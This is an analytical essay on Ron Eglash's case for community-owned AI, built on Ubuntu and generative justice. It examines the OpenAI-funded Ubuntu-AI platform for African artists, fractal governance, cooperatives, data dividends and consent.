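# Ron Eglash on Ubuntu philosophy as a model for community-governed AI

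## Ubuntu, generative justice and the project that joined them

Ron Eglash, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the people whose work and data feed artificial intelligence should own and govern it together. He supports this with Ubuntu, an ethic from sub-Saharan Africa which holds that a person becomes a person through relations with others. He combines Ubuntu with his own theory of generative justice, the view that those who create value should control its production and share directly in its benefits.

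Eglash came to AI from other fields. The short biography accompanying *AI at Africa's Crossroads* (2024), the abstract of a keynote talk, lists a first degree in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, followed by a master's in systems engineering and a doctorate in the history of consciousness, all at the University of California. His research as a Fulbright scholar led to his book *African Fractals*, on patterns in African design that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. His software, Culturally Situated Design Tools, teaches mathematics and computing through indigenous and vernacular arts. Before he became an academic, he worked at both ends of the Silicon Valley pay scale, soldering circuit boards by hand in one job and writing chip-design software in another. In *An Introduction to Generative Justice* (2016), he recalls how well-paid staff could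 boast of their creative workplace while the assembly workers sat in the building next door.

Eglash has written most of his work on AI with others. His recurring co-authors are Audrey Bennett, a professor of design at Michigan; Kwame Porter Robinson, who trained there; and Micheal Nayebare, a doctoral student from Uganda.

### Ubuntu and relational personhood

"Ubuntu" is a word in Zulu, Xhosa and Ndebele; the Shona of Zimbabwe say *hunhu*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* ties it to the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", and to the formula "I am because we are", which the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti published in 1969. The Kenyan literary scholar James Ogude, in To the Best of Our Knowledge's *'I Am Because We Are'*, speaks of "a relational form of personhood", in which relations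 with others make someone a person, so the individual does not come first.

The saying can be read as a description, but it is also an instruction. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds in it the claim that a human being's identity depends causally, and even metaphysically, on a community. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019) reads the maxims as instructions to become real persons by relating to others. Personhood in this sense is an achievement, and someone who lives badly has failed to develop the valuable part of human nature.

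The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an everyday practice among the Korekore-Nyombwe of northern Zimbabwe. Households would give a stranger water before he asked for directions, because they believed his life and welfare mattered as much as their own.

The other is the rotating savings group. Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*, write that people often practise Ubuntu by pooling resources, and they cite a chapter by Njie from a book on these savings groups. Ten neighbours might each put in $10 a month, and each month a different one takes home the $100. After ten months everyone has received as much as they put in, but each has had enough money at one time to buy stock or pay a school fee. The first to take the pot in effect borrows from the other nine, who have little security beyond knowing her.

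Scholars of Ubuntu disagree about how far the community comes before the individual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says that the individual is "submerged within the community" and that the community's interests matter more. Michael Onyebuchi Eze, whom it cites as a dissenter, holds that individual and community form each other simultaneously and neither has priority. This matters in practice for any scheme of joint ownership, because a member who wants to go against the group has a much better case on Eze's reading.

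The name Ubuntu also covers less of Africa than its use in AI ethics might suggest. Eglash did much of his fieldwork on crafts in Ghana, where the Akan have a separate philosophy of the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes it as communal too, though with room for a common humanity that has value from the start. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard favour bringing Ubuntu into AI ethics, but in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion discourse* (2022) they grant that its communitarian approach is not unique to Africa.

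### Generative justice

Eglash's theory of generative justice is older than his use of Ubuntu. The Center for Generative Justice, the group around him, lists a talk on it from 2013 and a first conference in 2014. The fullest early statement is the 2016 essay, which does not mention Ubuntu. It starts from Karl Marx's idea of alienated labour, that the factory worker, unlike the artisan, loses both the product and any pleasure or pride in making it. Eglash accepts this diagnosis but rejects the usual remedy, distributive justice, which, as he describes it, lets extraction go on and then has someone at the top share out the proceeds. He wants the value to stay with its producers or come back to them.

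Eglash's definition of generative justice has three parts. Everyone has a right to generate unalienated value, which stays with or returns to those who produced it, and to take part directly in its benefits. Those who generate value have a right to create their own conditions of production. Their communities have a right to look after self-sustaining paths for circulating that value. An arrangement can provide some of these rights without the others. A well-paid weaver with no say over hours, designs or tools shares in the benefits but lacks the second right. A cooperative that runs itself democratically but depends each year on a donor lacks the third.

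The opposite of this is value extraction, which means taking value from its source without returning enough for the source to renew itself. Nayebare and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

- **Ecological value.** Loggers who clear-cut a forest take timber and also destroy the forest's capacity to grow back.
- **Labour value.** Dull, badly paid work wears people out faster than they can recover.
- **Social value.** Communities renew themselves through civic habits and ordinary sociability, and social media companies that mine attention and data damage both.

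They add that AI threatens to worsen extraction in all three domains, through its carbon footprint, its labour practices and its taking of images and text. In 2016 the third kind of value was called "expressive value" and covered free speech, sexuality, spiritual practice and creative media. The later term shifts the emphasis from what a person may express to what holds a community together, which brings the theory closer to Ubuntu.

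Taking from a source is not extraction if the source can recover. Nayebare and colleagues use the example of compost. An organic grower harvests a crop but returns plant remains and other waste to the soil, which recovers and can produce another crop the next year.

Eglash's human example is Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) farming around the time the first European colonists arrived. The men of the tribal council allotted land to the clans, but the clan mothers chose those men and could remove them. The clan mothers also organised the labour collectives that worked each family's farm. Most of the harvest went to the families in the collective, and produce from common land was used to feed people at public events. The people who grew the food therefore ate it themselves and helped govern the farming.

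Eglash acknowledges that his modern example, Arduino, is less clear-cut. Arduino is a small programmable circuit board with an open design, which anyone may copy, alter and sell. SparkFun, an American firm that makes the boards, let an assembly worker cross the hall to question the engineers and eventually move on to designing test equipment. But SparkFun still had bosses and bought its bare copper boards from ordinary mass production, so "unalienated" is a matter of degree. Eglash also leaves open how to define the term without relying on nostalgia for the handmade, which any advertiser can imitate. His examples include the underpaid Starbucks "barista" and Burger King's "Artisan bun".

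### "Relational" as the opposite of "alienated"

The 2023 interim report connects the two ideas in one sentence, where Nayebare and colleagues write that Ubuntu shares the idea of a relational economy with generative justice, "insofar as 'relational' is understood to mean the opposite of 'alienated'". A later web version of the same text, *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), drops the condition and says that "relational" is "by definition the opposite". This change turns a way of using the word for the sake of the argument into a claim about what the word means. That claim is false as it stands, since a landlord and a tenant are in a relation too.

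A likely source for the step is an earlier project on kente, the patterned hand-woven cloth of Ghana. Tourists there often buy factory cloth printed with kente patterns, and weavers cannot match the price. In *Authente-Kente*, Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2020) set out to build a phone app that could tell the two apart. They took images of eight woven and eight printed cloths, cut 125 small squares from each image and trained a classifier on part of the set. The classifier was right on 88 percent of 500 squares from cloths not used in training. This result is promising but rests on little evidence, since at 125 squares a cloth, the 500 came from only four cloths, and seven of the eight woven pieces in the set were museum items. The team also calculated that in a market where 5 percent of the cloth is fake, a verdict of "fake" would be correct only 29 percent of the time.

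The app was meant to be a small part of something larger, in which buyers would also see videos of the weaver at work, learn what a pattern means and perhaps talk to its maker. Robinson and colleagues argue that kente gets much of its worth from the buyer's link to the maker, which a shopper in a mall has lost. To explain that link, they quote Curry and Koczberski, who study economies in which gift exchange survives alongside the market. In gift exchange, the gift carries something of the giver and is "never fully alienated from the person". Robinson and colleagues were therefore already contrasting "relational" with "alienated" three years before the interim report.

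But Curry and Koczberski's remark supports only the claim that if an exchange is relational in their sense, the value in it is not fully alienated. Value can also stay unalienated without people being related in the way Ubuntu has in view. Someone can download an Arduino design, improve it and post the result for others to use. The value circulates just as Eglash would like, but she need not know or care about anyone else who worked on the board. In the case of compost, there may be no second person at all. And if "relational" means simply living in close relations with others, a relational exchange can still involve alienated value. A woman who cooks for a large household may have lifelong ties to everyone at the table and no say over her work. Eglash's second right covers that problem, but the word "relational" does not.

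A deeper difference concerns who may claim what. Under generative justice, a person has a claim because she generated value. The stranger at the Korekore door has generated nothing for the household and gets water anyway. Applied to AI, generative justice gives ownership to the people whose images, text and labour went into a system. An ethic of persons would also have to consider people who contributed nothing to the system but have to live with its decisions. Equating the two does not show how to weigh their claims against the contributors'.

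Still, equating Ubuntu with generative justice is useful to both. The designer of an online platform cannot work out from "A person is a person through other persons" whether to pay artists or who should set the rules. Generative justice turns the maxim into questions the designer can check, about where the money goes, who decides and whether the arrangement can last. Ubuntu, in turn, gives a reason why money alone would not be enough. Nayebare and colleagues accept that the lottery they planned to use to pay artists sounds "depersonalized and individualized", and they prefer a class that meets the maker of a kente cloth to one that only looks at the cloth. Neither position would make much sense if only the flow of value mattered. The demand for ownership, however, comes from generative justice, especially its second right, since someone could accept everything in the Ubuntu maxims and favour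 a generous public agency instead.

Nayebare and colleagues write that the term Ubuntu "is not original to us" and credit three earlier works with proposing it as a guide for AI: Sabelo Mhlambi's 2020 paper on Ubuntu as a framework for AI governance, Abeba Birhane's 2021 article on relational ethics, and *Authente-Kente*. The last credit is puzzling because the accepted manuscript of *Authente-Kente*, which Eglash and Bennett co-wrote, supplied the relational economy but never mentions Ubuntu.

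### The OpenAI grant

The money to test the idea came from a programme with a different purpose. On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". The sample questions were about what an AI should say or show, such as whether assistants may give medical advice, how they should answer questions about the views of public figures, and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks for "a CEO". Applicants could write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the scope to model behaviour and excluded other topics, including economic impact and the distribution of benefits.

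In *Ubuntu-AI*, an article from the Stamps School of Art & Design, the Michigan school where Bennett teaches, Eglash recalls that OpenAI had asked for public deliberation on AI policy, such as which questions an AI should refuse. "We proposed instead that we examine how to democratize the economics of AI," he says, with ownership going ideally "to the grassroots". He credits OpenAI with agreeing. The scope of OpenAI's published call confirms how far the proposal departed from it. The article also says AI developers invited Eglash and Bennett to take part, whereas OpenAI describes an open competition.

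OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries for the ten grants. In its original call, OpenAI promised $100,000 to each recipient, so the programme came to $1 million and Ubuntu-AI's part of it to $100,000, although the 2024 phrase "awarded $100,000 to 10 teams" could suggest that the teams shared a single $100,000 award.

With the grant, the team built Ubuntu-AI, an online platform where African artists register and license their work. Nayebare and colleagues give two reasons for starting with African art and design. One is reparation for colonial injustice. The other is that African artists and designers are especially exposed to the "AI double bind", in which creators either give their work to AI without payment or stay out and are invisible in AI output. When the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about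 African art, one suggestion was when Picasso had come under the influence of African art.

The Stamps article names Bennett and Eglash as recipients of the grant, but Bennett is not among the six authors listed on the interim report of September 2023. By then the platform could store contributors' comments on one another's work. Forums were to follow soon, and software for group deliberation "eventually", so that ownership and governance could pass to the contributors.

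## Community ownership against company and state control

In the autumn of 2023, the ten teams with OpenAI grants met weekly to compare their methods. One team modelled its process on peace negotiations, another on case law, and a third on the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The next year, Eglash's team argued in *AI governance through fractal scaling* (Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues, 2024) that even democratic rules about an AI's answers are not enough without a foundation of community ownership. Under community ownership, the people who contribute to an AI system or dataset, or work with it, jointly own and control it.

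### Why ownership comes first

Eglash and colleagues argue that AI may come to influence who gets work, which sellers reach a market and how people use land. They write that this influence "could make macro-level policies irrelevant" if large companies or authoritarian states own the AI. Suppose every country agreed on how a company's chatbot should answer questions about voting rights, and the chatbot complied. The same company's software could still set delivery riders' pay in a town and determine which local shops appear in a search, and the agreement would give the riders and shopkeepers no say in this.

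But "irrelevant" is too strong, because a rule that stops a chatbot from giving false vaccine advice protects a child no matter who owns the chatbot. Still, the argument does show that agreeing on what a chatbot should say leaves most of its owner's power intact.

Eglash and colleagues call it "often unhelpful" for the state to take wealth and redistribute it. They point to the Soviet Union, Cuba and China, where they find poverty, pollution and loss of civil rights at least as bad as under very unequal capitalism. In *Computing for Community-Based Economies*, Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2025) argue that a command economy has to go wrong. They draw on Selucky's account of why Marx called for production to be centralised. According to that account, if workplaces kept their independence, skilled workers would refuse the same pay as the unskilled, companies would compete, and capitalism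 would rebuild itself after the revolution. The state therefore has to abolish the independence that generative justice is meant to protect.

This evidence comes from communist states, so it is of little use for judging democracies that tax private firms and spend the money on pensions or health care. Neither paper examines how those democracies have done. The remaining argument against such redistribution comes from *Computational reparations as generative justice* (2024), in which Eglash, Robinson and three colleagues hold that the damage of extraction "cannot be repaired by simply transferring money". A monthly cheque would not give a displaced weaver the control over her work that generative justice requires. So redistribution may be incomplete without being a failure, and a government could tax AI companies heavily while communities built their own systems.

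Eglash and his co-authors still want government to play a role. They praise Los Angeles County for favouring worker-owned firms in public contracts, and California for a 2019 law that lets cities and counties set up public banks. Robinson and colleagues hope for local economies that thrive "alongside, and eventually beyond, the state", but they want substantial government support in the meantime.

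### Global rights and local rules

Eglash and colleagues propose what amounts to multiscale governance, in which people worldwide decide on universal rights together while communities own and run AI locally. They write that an AI asked whether education is harmful to women should answer "no" wherever the person asking lives. But local people should decide who owns the system, what work it does and how its income circulates.

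They take the model from trees. A tree's trunk takes years to grow and hardly moves, while its twigs can snap in a storm and regrow in spring. American law is structured similarly. The Constitution is hard to amend, state laws change more often, and a neighbourhood ordinance could change overnight. The most general rules are therefore the most stable, and the local ones can adapt quickly. Local ordinances must not conflict with state law, nor state law with the Constitution.

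Eglash and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the trunk last because it is slow to change. The United States did not abolish slavery until 1865. They argue that local abolitionists acted first, and that changes in regions, states and finally the Constitution followed. In 1851 the Boston Vigilance Committee freed Shadrach Minkins, who had been jailed under the fugitive slave law. The federal government prosecuted the committee's members, but a Boston jury cleared them.

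Eglash and colleagues use Wikipedia as their working example. Editors settle an article's content on its "talk" page. Roles that a company would assign from above emerge from that work, as do site-wide policies. The different language versions also organise themselves differently. The Polish and Italian Wikipedias, for instance, put more weight on standard templates. Eglash and colleagues describe this as "exactly the kind of multifractal freedom we need for AI", by which they mean shared principles at the large scale and self-government at the small scale.

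Wikipedia is good evidence that volunteers can run a large project with layers of rules. It is weaker evidence for local ownership, because a single charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and owns the trademark. The Polish editors govern their encyclopedia without owning its servers. If governing it is enough for them, a community might be content to govern an AI that someone else owns.

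### The fractal measure

A fractal is a shape whose parts repeat the form of the whole at smaller sizes, and its fractal dimension is a number that describes how the pattern fills space across those sizes. Eglash and colleagues think this number could help people running a public deliberation tell when a discussion is going well. They first calculate it for a simple tree.

A trunk with a volume of 1 splits into two branches, each 0.60 times as long and as thick as the trunk. Each branch has a volume of 0.60³, or about 0.22, so the two together have a volume of 0.44. Each branch splits in the same way, so the next level has a total volume of 0.44², or about 0.19. After five splits, the 32 end twigs have a total volume of 0.0165.

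Now plot each level as a point on a graph with logarithmic scales. The horizontal position, *x*, is 1 divided by the volume of a single branch, and the vertical position, *y*, is the total volume of all branches at that level. From one level to the next, *x* grows by a factor of 1/0.22, or about 4.55, while *y* shrinks by a factor of 0.44. The points lie on a straight line with this slope:

log 0.44 / log 4.55 ≈ −0.54

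So *y* = *x*^(−0.54), and the scaling exponent, β, is 0.54. Eglash and colleagues turn it into a dimension with a formula from signal analysis:

D = (2 − β) / 2 = (2 − 0.54) / 2 = 0.73

With the same method, the result rises to about 0.86 for three branches at each split and about 0.95 for four. Eglash and colleagues treat the two-branch tree as sparse, the three-branch tree as healthy and the four-branch tree as overgrown, like a birch with witches' broom disease. They also compare a pure tone, which has all its power at one wavelength, to dictatorship, and white noise, which spreads its power evenly, to anarchy. Fractal signals fall between the two, with most power at the longest wavelength and less at each shorter one.

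They then draw an online conversation as a tree in which every reply is a branch. They weight each comment by how much discussion followed from it. A comment with one reply counts as 1.1, and one that led to four replies counts as 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. The slope for the whole conversation is −0.78, so its dimension is (2 − 0.78)/2 = 0.61, which they call even sparser than the tree's 0.73.

None of this yet measures good deliberation. Eglash and colleagues made up the conversation, and they chose the factor of 1.1 to make the drawing easy to read. With a factor of 1.2, the same arithmetic would give the conversation a score of about 0.56. They correctly say that scores are comparable as long as the factor stays the same, but that rules out their own comparison with the tree, whose branches follow a different factor. They also accept that a score means little until someone has studied many real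 discussions and found how the good ones score.

A further difficulty is that forty people trading insults can produce the same tree of replies as forty people trading reasons. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Aragón and others of debates on Decidim, the software Barcelona uses for public participation. Long cascades of replies tended to go with negative comments, which Robinson and colleagues take as a sign that people were supplying counter-arguments. Perhaps they were, but a quarrel would produce the same pattern. The two-level proposal doesn't depend on the fractal dimension, because the reasons for changing a constitution more slowly than a parking rule are clear without it.

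### The case for company control

The case for letting a company write the rules for the model it builds is stronger than Eglash and colleagues allow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of it, with input from research, engineering, safety and legal staff. Outsiders can read it, tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or intended, and complain. The company also publishes tests of how well its models comply. The rules usually describe behaviour the company expects from its models within about three months, and OpenAI already has the engineers and computers to implement them. If a thousand communities each had their own model, they would have to agree on a change and then each make it separately.

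OpenAI's rules have layers too. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, but they can change defaults such as tone. OpenAI compares its rules document to a constitution supplemented by case law. So a company can have general rules that change slowly and specific ones that change quickly without giving up any ownership. Eglash and colleagues partly anticipate this point when they warn that an authoritarian hierarchy can also be fractal. They distinguish their model from such a hierarchy by whether the structure grows from below. Their case therefore depends entirely on who holds power at the bottom, which the tree comparison cannot establish.

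Companies also answer to the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI before they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general could block the restructuring, so they obtained promises that a petition would not have. But they answer to voters in their own states, which excludes people elsewhere whose work is in the training data, such as an artist in Kampala.

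For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how a model should respond to contentious requests. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. The two differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, put off others and rejected the rest. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released data meant to show both people's preferences and the values behind them.

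This was real consultation, and it changed the rules. But OpenAI chose the requests, participants had to read English, and the AI used for the comparison was trained on human preference data, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules. Participants never saw the final proposals. An internal review decided which to adopt, partly on grounds that rankings of single answers could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations. There may be good reasons for each rejection, but participants had no way to contest them. The questions were also all about a model's answers, so the exercise could not address what Eglash most wants to change.

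### Flat management and platform cooperatives

Eglash and colleagues consider whether a company could go further and let its workers manage themselves. They reply that firms have tried this under names such as "flat" management and "holacracy", which replace bosses with self-organising teams. They cite McCann and others, who connect these approaches with insecure work and hostility to unions, and a PC Gamer article about the games company Valve. They report declining diversity in some flat firms, and "Lord of the Flies" patterns of dominance. A magazine article about one company cannot show that flat management fails in general. The better reason for doubt is that owners who grant self-management can withdraw it.

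Eglash and colleagues prefer platform cooperatives, which are member-owned businesses that sell goods or services through a website or app. They write that these cooperatives have shown less extractive work practices, new opportunities for vulnerable gig workers and new kinds of collaboration such as data sharing. They cite Zhu and Marjanovic's *A Different Kind of Sharing Economy* (2024), which sorts 93 platform cooperatives into eight types by how they create value and for whom.

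That classification cannot support a claim about results. Zhu and Marjanovic took their cases from a directory in which cooperatives register themselves, and filled gaps from the cooperatives' own websites. They recorded whether each cooperative was open for business, in development or still a concept, but did not compare its members' pay or turnover with those of Uber drivers. Their review of earlier research lists common difficulties, including raising capital, matching the technical skill of large companies and attracting enough users.

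Ride-hailing shows how hard the last of these is. Passengers and drivers each go where they can find the other. According to OnLabor, a blog on labour law, Uber and Lyft also used investors' money to keep fares artificially low, which a cooperative can rarely afford to match. In New York, drivers built The Drivers Cooperative to compete with them. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) observed the cooperative for six months and interviewed 16 people. He found that its efforts to grow eventually split the membership from the platform, though he also credits it with legislative achievements.

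Evidence from elsewhere is more hopeful. OECD's *Platform cooperatives and employment* (2023) reports significant growth in recent years, along with difficulties in creating jobs and scaling up. The Cooperator's *Platform Taxi Cooperatives Gain Ground as Fairer Alternative to Ride-Hailing Giants* (2026) describes new ventures in Belgium and India, though the publication belongs to the cooperative movement and the Indian venture has government backing. Cooperatives can evidently exist in a market that large platforms dominate. It is much less clear whether they can grow there without outside money and keep their members in charge, and a large AI model costs far more than a taxi app.

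### Who decides what is global

Under multiscale governance, someone has to decide which questions are global and which are local. Eglash and colleagues suggest that the closer a policy is to enduring human rights, the wider its reach should be and the longer people should deliberate before changing it. This works for their own examples, such as whether to restrict voting by race, but less well where people disagree about what the rights are.

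In 1947, a year before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the United Nations asked American anthropologists for a report, expecting their support. The anthropologists replied that moral systems were too diverse for one set of rights. According to Eglash and colleagues, the anthropologists feared that Western nations would use "individual rights" as a pretext for criminalising homosexuality, restricting reproductive rights and requiring capitalist economics. Eglash and colleagues want to keep both the declaration and the objection. But an AI has to give some answer when someone asks how to get an abortion, and the declaration and the objection may support different answers.

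Their American example has the same difficulty. They mention the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade* as a break with precedent, but the decision also moved abortion from the national level to the states, and much of the dispute was about which level should decide. Americans have a court that can rule on that question, while Eglash and colleagues offer no counterpart for AI. They would like global principles to "bubble up" from local groups, perhaps with software that condenses long discussions in stages. Such software can help people find points of agreement, but the hard cases are those where they disagree. And if the principles come only from local groups, they will include any prejudice that most of those groups share.

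### Who pays for the computing

Robinson and colleagues considered applications that Detroit businesses might own together, and decided against a community-owned server farm for machine learning because it was not "low hanging fruit". They expect the labour of maintaining a shared platform to be the greatest limitation. They complain that public funders rarely back experiments with AI and robotics for grassroots groups, which leaves those groups without the results that might persuade a funder. Their own work depended on funding from the National Science Foundation, and Ubuntu-AI depended on funding from OpenAI.

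A community that owned its machines would still have to buy the chips. Robinson and colleagues link the chip industry behind Arduino boards to pollution and exploited labour, and conclude that almost any fair local arrangement today will have such ties somewhere in its supply chain. This concession is sensible, but it means community ownership of AI can remove only part of the extraction.

Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, are more optimistic because they think communities can use small models. Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in a remote New Zealand town. With the community's consent, it gathered 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, bought processors at half price and trained its own model of the Māori language, te reo. It also wrote a licence to stop others using the recordings against the community. Local people held the data, the hardware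 and the model, which shows that community ownership is possible for a well-defined task, but not that a town could build a general assistant. Kostakis and Tympas themselves call for shared computing cooperatives and sustained public funding, which would leave communities dependent on money the state could withdraw.

### When a community does harm

A community can mistreat its own members. One model that Robinson and colleagues admire is Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives in the Basque Country with more than 80,000 workers, but they also report the sociologist Sally Hacker's criticism of its sexism. They explain the problem by arguing that adding feminist concerns decades later does little good if the founders were all men. They recommend including, from the start, the people who usually lose out, so that the way a project develops already resembles the society it aims for. This is good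 advice for a new venture, but it offers less to a woman who joins an old one or to a minority that nobody thought of at the founding.

Outsiders are in an even weaker position. Farmers in one valley might jointly own an AI that manages their irrigation, vote on its rules and share its benefits. If they instruct it to draw as much water as the law allows, the wells in the next valley could run dry. Every member could be satisfied with this arrangement, but the neighbours would have no vote. Robinson and colleagues accept that some matters, including human rights and global warming, need state, federal and global institutions.

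Local ownership and universal rights conflict most over enforcement. If one company runs a model for the whole world, a regulator or a court knows whom to order to correct it. If a community runs a model on its own machines and decides that the model should tell girls to stay home from school, someone would have to make the community change it. The Constitution restrains a town because courts can strike down its ordinances and officials can enforce the ruling. Neither paper describes a body that could do the same to a community's AI.

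## Individual consent and payment against shared ownership

Under the individual consent model, each person separately permits or refuses the use of their data. This better protects people who disagree with their community. Suppose a weavers' guild votes to license its members' designs to an AI company, and one weaver objects because she made hers for funerals. With individual consent, her designs stay out regardless of the vote, and she does not have to give a reason.

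Individual consent is also easier to check. A judge can look for a person's signature agreeing to a particular use. To check whether "the community" agreed, the judge would first have to decide who belongs to it and who may speak for it. Some data is also so personal that a group's decision could hardly replace the individual's. For example, *DhoNam* (2025), a set of voice recordings in the Kenyan language Dholuo from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, has terms that forbid users to clone a speaker's voice, and a speaker's neighbours should not be able to waive that protection for her.

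### The AI double bind

Eglash and his co-authors do not dispute anyone's right to refuse, but they argue that a double bind penalizes refusal, because people must either let their work be used without pay or become invisible. Nayebare and colleagues expect AI to become the main way people find information, so a basket maker who withholds her pictures could lose buyers to one who gives hers away. If she gives in, she has formally consented, but under a threat that Nayebare and colleagues compare to blackmail.

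This argument is strongest when applied to a whole tradition. If one of a hundred basket makers withholds her pictures, an AI can still learn about the baskets from the other 99, and only her work is left out. If all hundred held out, a company that wanted the pictures would have to make an offer. But each maker has a reason to give in first, and they have no way to hold out together if each consents separately.

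It is less clear how much visibility artists lose by refusing to let AI train on their work. Nayebare and colleagues' evidence is a list of sample questions about African art that focused on Picasso. The list suggests that the AI covered African art badly, but nothing suggests that this was because African artists had refused. Giving work away does not guarantee visibility, since an image generator can learn from a thousand baskets without naming a maker. An AI that searches the web can also find an artist's shop without having trained on her pictures, so some artists may be able to refuse training and still be found.

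### Data dividends

A data dividend pays each person for the use of their data. Eglash and colleagues call the sums "meager" and warn that such schemes are open to manipulation, citing work by Bakir and others and by Moerel and Lyon. Nayebare and colleagues explain that the sums are small because a company gets value from data only in bulk, so one person's contribution is worth very little to it. If AI companies paid $40,000 for the work of 40,000 people, each would get $1, which would not cover the cost of sending it.

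But this result depends on the size of the fund. If the companies paid $40 million, each person would get $1,000. The calculation therefore shows only that dividends fail when companies pay little, and how much companies pay depends on whether contributors can bargain together. Eglash and colleagues have another objection that would apply even to a large payment. They write that art and designs are "not merely 'data'" but expressions of human creativity, and that AI should give artists tools as well as income.

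### When data concerns a group

Another objection to individual consent is that one person cannot consent on behalf of others whom the data also describes. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, warn that data for farming AI may include farm boundaries, which could expose farmers to land grabs. Adjacent farms have a common boundary, so a farmer who shares the boundaries of her farm also shares part of her neighbour's.

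This objection comes mainly from other scholars of Ubuntu. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes proposals for a data commons based on Ubuntu, in which people jointly govern data as a shared resource and treat consent, privacy and ownership as matters of relationship. Eglash and his co-authors do not make this argument in their accounts of Ubuntu-AI, but argue from lost visibility and small payments. The objection would also apply to their own platform, which leaves each artist to license her own images.

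The group objection shows that one person's agreement may not be enough, but it gives no reason to stop asking for it. The farmer's neighbour should have a say about the boundary, and the farmer should still be able to keep her own data private.

### How Ubuntu-AI works

Nayebare wrote the platform's code, drawing on his interviews with artisans in Detroit. Artists join through local organisations such as artists' associations, textile guilds and groups that work with women crafters. Each organisation keeps a list of its genuine members and sends out the invitations, because the team could not vet every applicant itself. This is sensible, but it gives the organisations a lot of power. An artist who has fallen out with the head of her guild may be unable to register.

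Once registered, the artist uploads a picture of her work and describes how and why she made it. She also writes questions that someone might ask an AI and whose answers could lead to her, such as which plants make the dyes for adinkra, a Ghanaian cloth printed with symbols. The team planned to use these questions to test a language model built on the collected material. Companies often pay people badly to write and score such tests, but the artist has a reason to write good questions because she wants buyers to find her. That also gives her a reason to exaggerate. Nayebare and colleagues accept that some contributors may add false or irrelevant material, and call this "a good problem to have" because it arises from people's freedom to act.

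Visitors who click on a picture can follow a link to wherever the artist sells her work, or contact her about a licence. The team had in mind neural style transfer, software that redraws one picture in the style of another. Someone might make a photograph of a tower look like basketry, and pay the basket maker. Because the user chooses the picture that supplies the style, it is clear whom to pay. This is rarely clear with a model trained on millions of pictures. A visitor could also pay for a high-resolution picture for a book, or for a live weaving demonstration.

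In the 2023 design, any AI company that wanted the whole collection had to pay into a fund for the artists. After the planned handover, contributors would decide matters such as whether entries need outside sources, as Wikipedia's do. The team made the code open source but not the data, so others can copy the software without getting the artists' work.

### The lottery

The team set aside $40,000 of its OpenAI grant to start the fund. It planned a lottery to avoid payments as small as a dollar, with a different "artist of the week" receiving $1,000 each week for 40 weeks.

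A lottery changes who gets the money without adding to it. With 40,000 contributors and no repeat winners, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, which is worth $1 on average. But the team would make 40 payments instead of 40,000, and each would be large enough to buy a loom or pay a few months' rent.

The platform later had about 400 contributors, for whom the case for a lottery is much weaker. An equal split would have given each of them $100, which is well worth sending. The lottery would have given 40 of them $1,000 each and the other 360 nothing.

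Nayebare and colleagues present the lottery as an application of the African tradition of pooling resources. But in a rotating savings group, every member receives the pot once. Giving each of 400 artists a turn at $1,000 a week would take 400 weeks and $400,000. The team also planned to let artists combine their tickets and split any winnings, which would bring the lottery closer to the tradition. Ten artists who combined tickets would have had about a two in three chance of winning at least one prize, though each would still have won $100 on average.

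It is unclear whether the lottery took place. The later web version of the team's report leaves out both the lottery and the fund that companies would pay into. Nayebare and colleagues write there that they used the grant to pay artists for taking part, and that "over $40,000" has gone to them. That total fits the original plan, but it would also fit payments of about $100 to everyone. Either way, the money came from a research grant, so it is not evidence that AI companies will pay for the collection.

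### Results in Africa and Detroit

Local project managers helped the team sign up its 400 or so contributors in Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. According to the Stamps School of Art & Design, visitors can negotiate a price with the artist for a product or for a licence to train AI on an image. Artists have also tried a prototype tool for reusing fabric scraps. The user gives it a picture of the scraps and asks for, say, a hexagonal or flower-shaped bag, and it produces a picture of one. A data dividend would not provide this kind of help with making things. How much the tool helps depends on whether someone can sew the bag in the picture, which the published examples do not establish.

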